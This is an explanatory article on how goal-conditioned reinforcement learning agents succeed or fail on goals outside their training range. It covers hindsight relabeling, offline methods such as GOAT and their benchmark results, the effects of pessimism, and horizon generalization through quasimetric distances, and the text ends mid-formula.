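# How goal-conditioned agents fail on goals outside their training range

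## Goal-conditioned agents and what counts as a goal outside the training range

A goal-conditioned agent is a program, usually a neural network, that receives a goal as an input and chooses actions to reach it. For example, engineers might train a robot arm until it can push a block to each of thousands of target positions on the right half of a table, then give it a target on the left half. The arm is long enough to reach the new target and the input is still two coordinates, but one of them is outside the training range, so success depends on how the network handles it.

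Goal-conditioned agents are appealing because one trained network can handle many goals, including some that nobody listed in advance. How wide a range of goals one network can handle matters in practice for robotics. It also bears on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal.

### The basic quantities

The state *s* is the agent's situation at one moment. For the arm, it consists of the joint angles and the block's position. The action *a* is what the agent does next, such as moving the gripper two centimetres to the left. The goal *g* describes what the agent should bring about, and may be a complete state or only part of one. The arm's goal is a position for the block, so the final angle of the elbow does not matter. A simple function *m*(*s*) extracts the part of a state that a goal describes.

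The reward usually depends only on whether the agent has reached the goal, so getting close earns nothing extra. *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses a common form, in which the agent gets 1 when *m*(*s*) is within a set tolerance of *g* and 0 otherwise. Other work gives −1 at every step until the agent reaches the goal.

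A goal-conditioned policy π(*a*|*s*,*g*) gives the probability of each action *a* in state *s* when the goal is *g*. The value function *V*(*s*,*g*) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from *s* onward if it follows the policy toward *g*. A reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γ^*t*, where γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.98 and a single reward of 1 on arrival, a goal 10 steps away has a value of about 0.82 and a goal 50 steps away about 0.36. So the value function also measures how near a goal is, in steps rather than physical distance.

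### One network for all goals

Early methods kept a separate value function for every goal. Leslie Kaelbling did this with tables in 1993, and in 2011 Richard Sutton and colleagues built Horde, a collection of value functions that all learn from one stream of experience (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, 2026). Such a system cannot estimate values for a goal that has no value function of its own.

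Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) took the step to unseen goals in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, training a single network to estimate *V*(*s*,*g*) for any state and any goal. Their preferred procedure starts with a table of known values, with a row for each observed state and a column for each training goal. Many cells may be empty. Matrix factorization then finds a short list of numbers for each row and each column, so that multiplying a row's list by a column's list entry by entry and adding the products gives the known value. Next, one network learns to produce the row's list from the state, and another learns to produce the column's list from the goal. For a new goal, the goal network computes a new list, which is combined with the state's list to estimate the value. In a small maze with deadly lava squares, lists of seven numbers were enough to reach about 90% of the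 best possible policy quality.

Schaul and colleagues distinguished several kinds of success. Filling an empty cell means estimating the value of a familiar state and a familiar goal that were never paired in training. When they trained on a random half of the goals and tested on the other half, the estimated values were good enough to be useful, which they attributed to similar goals having similar descriptions and the random half covering every part of the maze. Goals in a new part of the space were harder. In a room that held no training goals, policy quality was only 24%, on a scale where random movement scores 0 and optimal behavior 100. Even there, the agent was helped by having already encountered the room's *states* and by features shared between the two networks.

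Universal value functions left a practical problem open. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching its goal, it almost never gets any reward before it is trained. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a row of *n* switches that the agent must set to a random target pattern, flipping one switch per step. With 40 switches there are about a trillion patterns, and blind search will not find the right one.

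Their remedy, hindsight relabeling, treats a state that the agent happened to reach as if it had been the goal. It works like this:

1. The agent attempts a goal *g*, say a spot near the right edge of the table, and the block ends up somewhere else.
2. The program stores every step of the attempt with the goal *g* and the reward actually earned, which is that of a failure.
3. It picks a state that the agent reached later in the same attempt and reads off the goal *g*′ = *m*(*s*) which that state satisfies.
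4. It stores the same steps again with *g*′ in place of *g*, and recomputes the rewards. The attempt now counts as a success.
5. The network trains on both copies.

The swap is legitimate because the goal influences which actions the agent chooses but has no effect on what those actions do to the block. It requires a learning algorithm that can use data gathered while the agent was pursuing a different goal. A standard deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each action, solved the switch puzzle with up to 13 switches. With relabeling, it solved the puzzle with 50. The basic algorithm failed to make a simulated arm push, slide or lift an object, but the version with relabeling solved all three tasks almost perfectly.

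Step 3 matters most for goals outside the training range. Every relabeled goal is *m*(*s*) for a state *s* that the agent has visited. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four ways of choosing that state: the last one of the attempt, a later one, any one from the same attempt, or any one from all of training so far. None of them can yield a position where the block has never been. If the block strays onto the left half by accident, relabeling gives the agent an example of success at a left-hand goal, so the range that counts includes wherever the block went, not only where the engineers told it to go. If the block never strays there, relabeling adds no left-hand goals. Matthews and colleagues note that other schemes draw goals at random or from a generative model. These goals may be places the block has never been, but relabeling a trajectory with a goal it never reached yields only an example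 of failure. The agent may still succeed at such a goal if the network generalizes beyond its examples of success.

### Three terms for how the training works

Behavior cloning trains a policy to copy the actions in a dataset. The goal-conditioned version gives the network a state and a goal, compares its action with the recorded one, and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. The method's best-known weakness is that small errors accumulate until the robot reaches states that the demonstrations rarely or never contained, where its actions get even worse (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). An unfamiliar goal makes this problem worse because the input is unlike the training data from the first step.

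Temporal-difference learning estimates the value of a state from the estimated value of the state that follows it. After a step from *s* to *s*′ with reward *r*, the update is

*V*(*s*,*g*) ← *V*(*s*,*g*) + α[*r* + γ*V*(*s*′,*g*) − *V*(*s*,*g*)],

where α sets the size of the correction. Suppose one push separates the block from its goal, and the network has learned that this position has a high value. A position two pushes away then gains value as soon as the agent moves from it to the nearer one, and over many updates the information travels backward from the goal. For a goal that never enters an update, *V*(*s*,*g*) is whatever the network happens to output.

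Offline training means learning from a fixed dataset without further interaction with the environment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this is attractive because trial and error can be slow, expensive or dangerous. Both behavior cloning and temporal-difference learning can run offline. However, the dataset fixes the training range. An agent that trains by acting may eventually knock the block to the left and learn from it, but an offline agent can learn only from the pushes in its dataset.

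### Four ways to leave the training range

The training range is the set of goals, distances, start-goal pairs and object counts that occurred in training. A test can fall outside this range in any of these respects and within it in the rest.

The left half of the table is a new region, where no training goal lay. Most people have this case in mind, and engineers still design for it. *Bilinear Flow Policy* (2026), for example, presents a robot policy meant for goals beyond those in its demonstrations.

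A goal in a familiar position can still be outside the training range if it is farther from the start than any goal in training. Suppose the arm has trained all over the table, but only on pushes of a few centimetres, and now has to move the block from one end to the other. In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) define a policy as generalizing over the horizon if being optimal for all start-goal pairs closer than some threshold makes it optimal for all pairs. They assume that the short tasks cover the entire state space, and they don't analyse unseen states.

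A start and goal can form a new pairing even when both locations and the distance between them appear in the training data. For example, if blocks from the front of the table always go to the left corner in training and blocks from the back always go to the right corner, then moving a block from the front to the right corner is a new pairing. Ghugare (2024) argues in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* that plain supervised learning methods should not be expected to manage this, even with very large datasets and models. In *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) still describe poor generalization to tasks that combine known pieces as a problem for policies trained offline.

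Finally, a goal may involve more objects than there were in training. An arm that has learned to arrange three blocks may be given five. If the network takes the scene as a fixed-length vector with one slot per block, the vector has no slots for the fourth and fifth.

Real tests often combine different ways for a goal to be outside the training range. Yang and colleagues trained agents to move a point in the plane, with goals mostly on the upper half of a circle of radius 10, and tested them on full circles of radius 10 and 20. A goal at the bottom of the larger circle is both in a new region and farther away, so we can't tell from a failure there alone which of the two caused it.

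### Support and convex hull

One of two common ways to define exactly where the training range ends is to use the support of the training distribution, which is the set of places where training goals can turn up. A goal is out of support if it has zero probability under that distribution. With continuous positions, every exact point has zero probability, so the test is whether some small disc around the goal has zero probability. If one training goal in a thousand lies on the left half of the table, left-hand goals are rare but in support. A network may handle them badly, but it has trained on some of them.

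The convex hull of the training goals is the smallest convex region that contains them all. If each training goal is a pin on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the pins. In an idealized version of the point task, the training goals lie along the upper half of a circle of radius 10 around the origin. The band follows the arc and closes along the diameter, so the hull is a half-disc. The goal (0, 5) is well inside the hull but out of support, because the nearest training goal is five units away. The goal (0, −10), at the bottom of the circle, is outside both the hull and the support.

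The hull also depends on the coordinates. If we describe the same pins by their distance from the origin and their angle, they all have distance 10 and angles from 0 to 180 degrees, so their hull is a straight segment. The goal (0, 5) has distance 5 and now falls outside the hull, though neither the goal nor the data has moved. The goal has a gap around it in both coordinate systems, which makes support a more robust notion than the hull, though support is hard to estimate from a finite sample.

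The hull stops being informative when there are many coordinates. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that in more than about 100 dimensions a new data point almost never falls inside the hull of the training data. For points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions, they cite a theorem that a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if there are more than roughly 2^(*d*/2)/*d* training points, which is about 11 trillion for *d* = 100. This is because nearly all of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. In 100 dimensions, the outer 5% of the radius holds more than 99% of the volume. Using a network's internal features in place of raw pixels doesn't help much. With 30 features from a trained image network, about 1% of the test images from ImageNet, a large photo collection, lay inside the hull.

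Image classifiers still do well on test images outside the hull, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside it does not predict failure. The distance from the hull may still matter. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also finds test images outside the hull in a 64-dimensional feature space, but describes the extrapolation as limited in extent. The hull is therefore a reasonable first check for an arm whose goal is two coordinates, but it is close to useless for an arm that receives its goal as a photograph, because an ordinary new photograph of a block on the right half would also fall outside.

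### A rule that covers every goal

The point task of Yang and colleagues has a simple solution, which is to move by *g* − *s*, the goal minus the current position, limited to one unit per step in each direction. Starting from (0, 0), the point reaches the goal (3, −7) by moving by (1, −1) three times and then by (0, −1) four times. The rule is the same everywhere in the plane, so an agent that has learned it can reach any goal there.

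A network that fits its training goals may not have learned the correct rule, which is to move toward the goal. Suppose every demonstration starts at the origin and heads straight for a goal in the upper half-plane. The goal is then never below the point, so every recorded vertical move is upward or zero. A faulty rule could always move the point up by the size of the vertical gap, to a maximum of one unit. It would match the correct rule at every step of the training data, so both would have zero error, and more data of this kind could not separate them. If the point starts at the origin and the goal is (0, −10), the correct rule takes it there in ten steps. After ten steps of the faulty rule, the point is at (0, 10), twice as far from the goal as when it started.

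Which of the two rules a network ends up closer to depends on its architecture, the training method and the data. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, some methods moved the point into the lower half-plane and others kept it in the upper one. Varied starting positions would have ruled out the faulty rule, since a point that sometimes starts above its goal has to move down. They also change which goals count as new. The pushing policy of Andrychowicz and colleagues receives the target's position relative to the block. In training, both positions came from the same square, 30 centimetres on a side, so the training data included displacements of up to 30 centimetres in either direction. If the block starts just inside the left edge and the target is 10 centimetres beyond it, the target is outside the training square but requires only an ordinary short push to the left. However, the policy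 also receives the gripper's absolute position, which leaves the range where most of the training took place as the arm follows the block over the edge.

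## Goals in regions the training data did not cover

In 2023, Yang and colleagues published the first systematic study of how agents trained offline handle goals in regions the training data did not cover. Earlier work on offline training had mostly tested agents on goals in the dataset. Yang and colleagues began with the point task, where the correct rule is simple enough to write down, and then built a benchmark of simulated robot tasks.

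### Five training methods on the point task

Yang and colleagues tested agents on goals placed on two circles, with radii of 10 and 20. They made three training datasets: ten clean expert trajectories, ten noisy trajectories, and fifty noisy trajectories. All three lie mainly on the upper half of the smaller circle, so half of that circle's goals are familiar. An agent could score about 50% there without reaching any goal in the lower half.

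Behavior cloning copies every action in the dataset, and a second version adds hindsight relabeling. Plain value learning estimates *Q*(*s*,*a*,*g*), the value of taking action *a* in state *s* when the goal is *g*, and trains the policy to choose the action with the highest estimate. Pessimistic value learning does the same but lowers the estimates for actions missing from the dataset. Weighted imitation also copies the dataset's actions but gives more weight to those that turned out well. The table shows the percentage of goals reached on the smaller circle and then on the larger one, averaged over five training runs.

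| Method | 10 clean trajectories | 10 noisy | 50 noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 67 / 45 | 29 / 6 | 57 / 10 |
| Cloning with relabeling | 72 / 3 | 66 / 12 | 98 / 33 |
| Plain value learning | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 60 / 16 |
| Pessimistic value learning | 39 / 1 | 52 / 16 | 84 / 75 |
| Weighted imitation | 82 / 40 | 94 / 53 | 96 / 81 |

Behavior cloning did surprisingly well with clean data, reaching 45% of the goals on the larger circle, which were twice as far out as most of its training goals. But it copies random detours as closely as good steps, so noise in the data cut its success rate to 6%, and five times as much noisy data barely helped.

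Plain value learning failed for a different reason. Nothing in the dataset corrects the value estimates for actions that nobody tried, so some are too high by chance, and the policy favors those actions. An agent that could act in its environment would try such an action and lower the estimate when it failed. The offline agent could not make this correction, and its trajectories were erratic.

Weighted imitation did well on all three datasets, though it wasn't the best in every column and its results varied a lot between training runs. It weights each action by exp(β*A*), with β = 2 here. The advantage, *A* = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′,*g*) − *V*(*s*,*g*), measures how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual choice. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends at the goal, and γ = 0.98. Being at the goal then has a value of 50, and being ten steps away has a value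 of about 40.9. If the value estimates are exact, a step toward the goal from ten steps away has an advantage of 0 and a weight of 1. A step away from the goal has an advantage of about −1.6 and a weight of about 0.04, so it has little effect on the policy. Training also doesn't search for the action with the highest estimated value, so errors in the values of untried actions do less harm.

### The robot benchmark

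The benchmark has nine groups of tasks. In each, either a simulated arm reaches for a point or pushes, lifts or slides an object, or a simulated hand moves its fingers to target positions. Each group has one dataset, one test inside the region the dataset covers, and one to three tests outside it. Of the 26 tests, 17 are outside. To collect the data, Yang and colleagues ran an agent that had already learned the tasks by acting in the simulator, added noise and random actions, and threw away every trajectory that left the chosen region. The datasets range from 200 trajectories for reaching to 20,000 for sliding.

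The best method was GOAT (Generalizable Offline goAl-condiTioned RL), the weighted imitation method that Yang and colleagues developed in the same paper. Its best version succeeded 91.2% of the time inside the training region and 70.9% outside. GoFAR, a weighted imitation method from *How Far I'll Go* (2022), did nearly as well inside, with 83.3%, but fell to 40.5% outside. Behavior cloning fell from 59.5% to 21.7%. Yang and colleagues suspected that GoFAR did badly outside because it does not relabel goals, and adding relabeling greatly raised its success there.

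These averages slightly understate the problem. In four of the 17 outside tests, the object starts in the new region but the goal is in the old one, as when the arm must push a block from the left half of the table to the right. Averaging only the other 13 gives 68.1% for GOAT, 35.5% for GoFAR and 16.6% for behavior cloning. The hand task may have the opposite effect, because Yang and colleagues did not filter its data by region, so some of its "far" goals may be rare in the data rather than absent from it.

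The size of the drop depends on the task. In a reaching task, GOAT trained on points to the right and then reached 99.9% of the points on the left. Reaching requires little more than moving the gripper by the difference between its position and the goal, as in the point task. Sliding is much harder, because the arm has to hit a puck with the right force and direction to make it stop at the target. GOAT's success on sliding fell from 77.4% for near targets to 25.1% for far ones, and behavior cloning reached none of the far ones. But a simple task doesn't guarantee success, since behavior cloning fell from 92.0% to 30.4% on the same reaching task.

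### Pessimism as a cause of failure

Yang and colleagues concluded from both experiments that pessimism inhibits generalization to unseen goals. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why offline methods use it anyway. An agent that can act benefits from optimism about uncertain options, because trying them produces new data. An offline agent gets no new data, so optimism only makes it confidently choose poorly supported actions. Pessimistic methods therefore subtract from each estimate a penalty that grows with its uncertainty. Another form of pessimism acts directly on the policy. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) gives a version in which training maximizes the estimated return minus a penalty for departing from the recorded action.

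In the point task, a goal in the lower half requires downward moves. The clean dataset contains few of them, so the penalty falls on the very actions the goal requires, and the pessimistic agent stayed in the upper half. Yang and colleagues tried five penalty strengths, from 0.01 to 5, and the agent never reached more than 9% of the goals on the larger circle. On the robot tasks, they also tested a second pessimistic method, which penalizes disagreement among several value networks. Raising its penalty from 5 to 7 increased the success rate inside the training region slightly, from 68.5% to 69.9%, but reduced the rate outside it from 43.1% to 39.4%.

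However, the first pessimistic method did worse without its penalty. Removing the penalty leaves plain value learning, which never reached a goal after training on the clean dataset. On the robot tasks, adding the penalty to plain value learning raised success outside the training region from 23.7% to 46.5%. The pessimistic method's success rate dropped by 22 points when it left the region, similar to GOAT's 20-point drop. Its low average comes largely from sliding and hand tasks where it did badly even on familiar goals. After learning to lift objects on the right, it succeeded 83.5% of the time with both the object and the goal on the left, compared with 91.9% on the right.

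Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, offer an explanation that fits this mixed record. They argue that generalization depends on whether the pessimism respects the symmetries of the task, not on how strong it is. In their example, an arm with two joints has to reach the center of a circle with its hand. During training, its shoulder sits at one of four points on the circle, a quarter-turn apart. In the test, the shoulder can be anywhere on the circle. Turning the whole scene doesn't change which joint movements are best, so the correct values are the same at every angle.

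In infinitely wide networks, pessimism (lowering the values) of any size provably does no harm if the values are lowered in the same way at all four training positions and the best action stays far enough ahead of the others. With high probability, the network then chooses the best actions at the new positions too. Mild but uneven pessimism can provably do arbitrarily worse. In an experiment with ordinary networks, uniform pessimism ten times larger than the highest possible return left test performance at 0.99 out of 1. With uneven pessimism of size 1, the network was still perfect at the training positions but scored only 0.68 in the test.

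In offline training, the data determine where the penalty is largest. A dataset of mostly upward movements makes the penalty small for upward moves and large for downward ones, although the correct rule is the same for both. This would explain why, on the larger circle, the same strength of pessimism gave Yang and colleagues 1% with the clean dataset, 16% with the small noisy one and 75% with the large noisy one, since noise and volume both add movements in the missing directions. These results don't test the explanation directly, because the amount of data changed along with its balance. The positions that Weltevrede and colleagues tested also lie between training positions, so they are easier than the empty half of a table.

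### The error bound and its limits

Yang and colleagues designed GOAT around a bound on how much value a policy loses compared with the best policy, averaged over the test tasks:

loss ≤ 2*R*/(1 − γ)² × (imitation loss + expert gap + distribution shift + sample term).

Here *R* is the largest reward in one step. The bound assumes that the best action for a given state and goal is the same in training and testing. It holds with probability 1 − δ. The four terms are:

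- The imitation loss measures how far the policy is, on the training data, from the weighted actions that it copies. Ordinary training reduces it.
- The expert gap measures how far those weighted actions are from the best ones. Good weights reduce it, and so does dropping poor data.
- The distribution shift compares the start-goal pairs in training with those in the test. It is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of pairs, so it lies between 0 and 2.
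- The sample term is √((ln 2|Π| + ln(1/δ))/2*m*), where *m* is the number of training samples and |Π| the number of policies that the network can represent. More data reduces it. Yang and colleagues see this as a reason to relabel goals, though the formula assumes independent samples and relabeled copies of one trajectory are not independent.

With *R* = 1 and γ = 0.98, the values that Yang and colleagues use, the factor in front is 5,000. A policy can lose at most 50, the value of being at the goal forever, so the bound is informative only if the four terms add up to less than 0.01. For the shift alone to stay below that, the probability of any set of start-goal pairs must differ by less than half a percentage point between training and test. If none of the test pairs occur in training, the shift is 2 and the bound on the loss is at least 10,000.

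A tighter calculation wouldn't solve the problem. The faulty rule from the point task always moves the point up by the size of the vertical gap. On expert data with goals only above the starting point, both this rule and the correct one have zero imitation loss, and the other terms are also the same for both. Any bound built from these quantities must hold for both rules, so it must allow for complete failure on goals below the starting point. Ruling out the faulty rule requires an assumption about the form of the correct one.

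In their second theorem, Yang and colleagues prove that when the test goals are unknown, the worst-case shift is smallest if the weighted training pairs are spread evenly over the whole space. This suggests giving rare pairs more weight. But reweighting multiplies each pair's probability by some factor, so a pair with zero probability stays at zero. If a region is out of support, no choice of weights can produce an even spread, so reweighting only helps with goals that appear at least rarely in the training data.

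### What each part of GOAT contributed

GOAT approximates these weights with five value networks. Their estimates differ more where the data are sparse, and GOAT gives those start-goal pairs more weight, up to twice as much as the pairs the data cover best. This favored goals far from the current state and examples that the policy was still copying badly.

Yang and colleagues added the parts one at a time, starting from behavior cloning. The table gives average success on the nine tests inside the training region and the 17 outside it.

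| Method after each addition | Inside (%) | Outside (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 59.5 | 21.7 | 37.8 |
| + hindsight relabeling | 62.3 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| + advantage weights | 88.5 | 53.1 | 35.4 |
| + dropping most low-advantage data | 88.1 | 62.1 | 26.0 |
| + five value networks and extra weight for rare pairs | 90.3 | 67.9 | 22.4 |
| + stronger correction of overestimates | 91.2 | 70.9 | 20.3 |

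The advantage weights raised results outside the training region by 24.3 points, the largest gain there. But they raised results inside it even more, so the gap between the two didn't shrink. They make the agent better in general by keeping it from copying mistakes. The later additions raised results outside the region by almost 18 points and barely changed those inside it, so they did more for generalization.

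Half of that later gain came from dropping data with low advantages. A policy that copies two good ways around an obstacle may average them and run straight into it, and keeping only the best examples reduces that risk. The extra weight for rare pairs added 4.5 points. The last addition penalizes value estimates more for being too high than for being too low, which is a mild form of pessimism. This again suggests that pessimism does not always hurt generalization. These numbers depend on the order in which the parts were added, since a part may contribute less when others are already in place.

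In two further experiments, testing only on familiar goals would have missed most of the drop in success on unfamiliar ones. When Yang and colleagues gave more weight to nearby relabeled goals, success inside the training region rose from 88.1% to 88.4%, but success outside it fell from 62.1% to 59.5%. When they replaced GOAT's estimates for state-action pairs with estimates for states alone, success fell by 2.5 percentage points inside the region and 16.5 outside.

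### Whether the new goals are simply harder

Success may drop on far targets because the training data didn't cover them, or because they are difficult for any agent, including one that has trained on them. To separate the two causes, we would need the success rate of a policy trained on the full range for comparison, which Yang and colleagues don't report. The agent that collected their data would have been a natural choice, but they don't give its success rate in each region. They did let some agents continue training by acting on the full range of goals, but only to compare how fast they learned.

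Even without knowing the highest achievable score on a task, we know it is at least the best score any method got, because a goal that one method reaches is reachable. Behavior cloning scored 49 points below GOAT outside the training region, and physical difficulty can't explain that gap. This comparison doesn't show whether physical difficulty explains GOAT's own drop of 20 points.

The left-right tasks help separate the effect of missing data from that of physical difficulty, because the left half of the table is roughly a mirror image of the right half. If the arm has learned to push a block on the right, pushing it on the left should be about as hard physically. GOAT's success still fell from 96.2% to 75.6% for pushing, from 96.5% to 87.6% for lifting and from 82.0% to 52.5% for sliding. Most of these drops probably come from the missing data, though a real or simulated arm is never perfectly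 symmetric.

Sliding to far targets has no such control. The best result that Yang and colleagues list for it is 32%, from a variant of GOAT, and they describe even the policy that collected the sliding data as suboptimal. In *How Far I'll Go*, which tested the standard tasks without holding out a region, sliding had by far the lowest return of the arm tasks, at 2.7 for the best method, compared with 18.2 for pushing and about 30 for reaching. Returns are only a rough guide to difficulty because they also depend on how fast the agent reaches the goal. Still, the gap suggests that some of the fall from 77.4% to 25.1% reflects the difficulty of sliding, though there is no way to tell how much.

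### Training on more goals

The most direct remedy is to widen the training range. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) describes several methods that choose training goals at the edge of what the agent has explored, or in areas it has rarely visited. If the agent can act in the environment during training, pursuing such goals can extend the range by taking it to new places. The paper applies the idea to offline training by drawing goals from a distribution learned from the dataset. This can make better use of the data, but it can't produce examples of success in a region the data don't cover.

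Lawson and colleagues use a learned model to generate outcomes that the agent could achieve by combining behavior from different trajectories, then train a cloning policy with these outcomes as goals. The gains they report are on tasks that combine behavior already in the training data, so they are not evidence about regions the data did not cover.

Matthews and colleagues train a network on all goals at once. It takes only the state as input, without the goal that an ordinary goal-conditioned network also takes, and outputs values for every goal in a fixed list, so each step of experience can update all of them in a single pass. In a version of the game Craftax with 512 goals, training this way was only 34% slower than learning about one goal at a time, whereas relabeling every step with every goal would have been 264 times slower still. The network learned hard goals that the usual methods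 missed but sometimes did worse on easy ones, because it has to divide its capacity among all of them. The best results came from using it to teach an ordinary goal-conditioned network.

This helps an agent learn more about the goals on the list, but the network has no output for any other goal. For mazes, where goals are continuous positions, Matthews and colleagues lay a grid over the floor and replace each goal with the nearest grid point. We could lay a grid over the whole table, including the left half, but as with relabeling, the network would train only on failures for goals in that half until the block first happened to enter it.

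### The gap in 2026

For ordinary policies, there is no sign that the gap has narrowed. *Bilinear Flow Policy*, from October 2026, tests a modern goal-conditioned policy that learns from demonstrations and can represent several good ways of doing the same task. Working from images in simulation, the policy succeeded 91% of the time in familiar goal regions and 30% in new ones. On two real robot tasks, putting a mug on a plate and inserting a pipette into a test tube, its success rate fell from 85% to 18%. These drops are larger than the one Yang and colleagues found for behavior cloning in 2023, but the tasks and data differ, so the numbers can't be compared directly.

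The best method in the same study represents each new goal by its difference from a known one, and it did much better than the others. When it received exact positions from the simulator, it succeeded 98% of the time in familiar regions and 96% in new ones. When it worked from images, its success rate fell from 97% in familiar regions to 79% in new ones, and on real robots it fell from 97% to 50%. The real-robot results come from one trained policy per method.

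Physical difficulty can't be the main reason the ordinary policy failed here. Most of the simulated test regions mirror the training regions, and the best method reached goals in them after training on the same demonstrations. In an image-based task of pushing a cube from a fixed starting point to the untrained side, the ordinary policy succeeded 28% of the time and the best method 100%.

Replacing the ordinary policy's network with a more powerful transformer lowered its success rate in new regions from 30% to 20%, although the policy still performed excellently in familiar ones. Its error on held-out examples with familiar goals poorly predicted its error on new goals, so engineers can't rely on the usual validation test to pick the version that will generalize best.

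On the real robots, the ordinary policy often failed to grasp the mug or the pipette, even though the object was in the same pose as in training and only the plate or the test tube had moved. An unfamiliar goal can therefore disrupt even the parts of a task that don't depend on it.

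## Goals farther away than any in training

A robot arm trained only on short pushes may already have practiced every movement a long push requires. It can move a block from one end of the table to the other with a series of short pushes, each much like one from training, and only the goal is new. If the network responds to a distant goal as it would to a nearer one along the same route, the arm will succeed without any long pushes in its training data.

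Myers and colleagues define horizon generalization as a property of policies for which being optimal on all short trips is enough to be optimal on long ones. They measure distance as travel time under the best policy, so two points on opposite sides of a wall can be far apart. They proved that policies with this property exist and then measured how close real networks come to having it.

### Acting the same for a waypoint and a goal

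The proof rests on a property called planning invariance. Suppose a planner looks at the state *s* and the distant goal *g* and picks a waypoint *w* on the way. A policy is invariant to this planner if it chooses the same action for either one:

π(*a*|*s*,*g*) = π(*a*|*s*,*w*).

For example, if the block has to travel 80 centimetres to the right and the waypoint is 5 centimetres to the right, the arm makes the same push whether its goal is the final position or the waypoint. Breaking the long task into short ones then does not help, because the policy already acts as if the task were divided that way.

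The definition allows any planner, but matching one that picks bad waypoints would be useless. Myers and colleagues therefore use planners whose waypoints lie on a shortest path. Their experiments test whether the agent succeeds as often with the goal alone as with waypoints, which is a weaker condition than taking identical actions.

### Distances that obey the triangle inequality

Suppose a block can be at the back of a shelf (A), at the shelf's front edge (B) or on the floor (C). Pushing it from A to B takes two steps and from B to C one step. Getting from A to C then takes at most three steps, because going through B is always an option. This is the triangle inequality:

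*d*(*s*,*g*) ≤ *d*(*s*,*w*) + *d*(*w*,*g*).

Lifting the block from the floor back to the edge takes ten steps, so *d*(C,B) is 10 while *d*(B,C) is 1. A quasimetric is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality but may differ between going and returning.

Suppose the training data include trips from A to B and from B to C but none from A to C. An ordinary network might estimate the two short distances at 2 and 1 but the distance from A to C at 20, which is inconsistent because the route through B has length 3. One remedy is path relaxation, the basic step of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, which replaces an estimate with the length of the shortest route through any waypoint. Here it replaces 20 with 3.

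The other remedy is a network whose distances always satisfy the triangle inequality. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Myers and colleagues, 2025) uses a network that turns each state into a list of numbers and computes the distance from one state to another as the sum of two terms. One is the ordinary distance between the lists, and the other counts only decreases from the first list to the second. With a single number per state, say 3 for the floor and 1 for the shelf edge, the distance from floor to edge is 2 + 2 = 4 and the distance back is 2 + 0 = 2. The triangle inequality holds whatever numbers training produces.

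The agent picks the action that leaves the smallest distance to the goal, which amounts to maximizing value. In a deterministic environment, being *k* steps from the goal has γ^*k* times the value of being there already. Myers and colleagues define distance as the negative logarithm of that ratio, so it equals *k* × ln(1/γ) and is proportional to the number of steps.

### The proof by doubling

The argument for a deterministic environment goes as follows:

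1. Assume that the policy is optimal for every start and goal less than some distance *c* apart.
2. Take a goal *g* that is between *c* and 2*c* away, and a waypoint *w* on a shortest path to it, less than *c* from the agent. Since *w* is on a shortest path, *d*(*s*,*g*) = *d*(*s*,*w*) + *d*(*w*,*g*).
3. The agent's next action has no effect on *d*(*w*,*g*). An action that is best for reaching *w* is therefore also best for reaching *g*, and a policy that minimizes distance can choose it for both. (If several actions are equally good, it has to break the tie the same way each time.)
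4. By assumption, the policy's action for *w* is optimal, so its action for *g* is too. The goal is now one step nearer, and the same reasoning applies until the agent arrives.

The policy is therefore optimal within 2*c*. Repeating the argument with 2*c* in place of *c* extends this to 4*c*, then 8*c*. If *c* is 10 steps, ten doublings cover 10,240 steps.

Without planning invariance, there is no such guarantee. Myers and colleagues show this by taking a policy that is optimal up to *H* steps and giving it a bad action for one goal that is *H* + 1 steps away. The policy behaves the same on goals within *H* steps, so no test on those goals would reveal the fault.

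The proof makes two strong assumptions. The first is that the policy succeeds on short trips from every state, because a single doorway where it fails will block every long route through that doorway. The second is that every state appeared in training, so the theorem does not cover a robot arm that has only worked on the right half of a table and is asked to reach the left half. Myers and colleagues note that reaching unseen states would require further assumptions, for example about symmetry.

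A third condition is that the learned distances to faraway goals must not be too small. The triangle inequality only keeps them from being too large. Imagine a corridor of 12 squares, numbered 0 to 11, and a learned distance that includes a nonexistent six-step shortcut between squares 0 and 11. This distance is correct for all squares up to eight steps apart, and it satisfies the triangle inequality everywhere. But an agent on square 1 with its goal on square 11 will step back to square 0 and stay there, because the route through the shortcut appears to take 1 + 6 = 7 steps, fewer than the true distance of 10. The proof avoids this problem because Myers and colleagues define the agent's policy using the true shortest distance, which a trained network can only estimate.

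### How much success survives each doubling

In practice, an agent's success rate falls each time the distance to the goal doubles. Myers and colleagues describe this with η, the share of the success rate that remains after each doubling. If an agent always succeeds at its training distance and η = 0.8, it succeeds 80% of the time at twice that distance and 64% at four times.

They also define Reach, which is the area under the curve of success against distance. Let the training distance be 1, with perfect success up to that point, so that the first part of the area is 1. Between 1 and 2 the success rate is at least η, which adds at least η × 1. Between 2 and 4 it is at least η², which adds η² × 2, and between 4 and 8 it adds η³ × 4. In the worst case,

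Reach = 1 + η + 2η² + 4η³ + … = 1 + η(1 + 2η + (2η)² + …).

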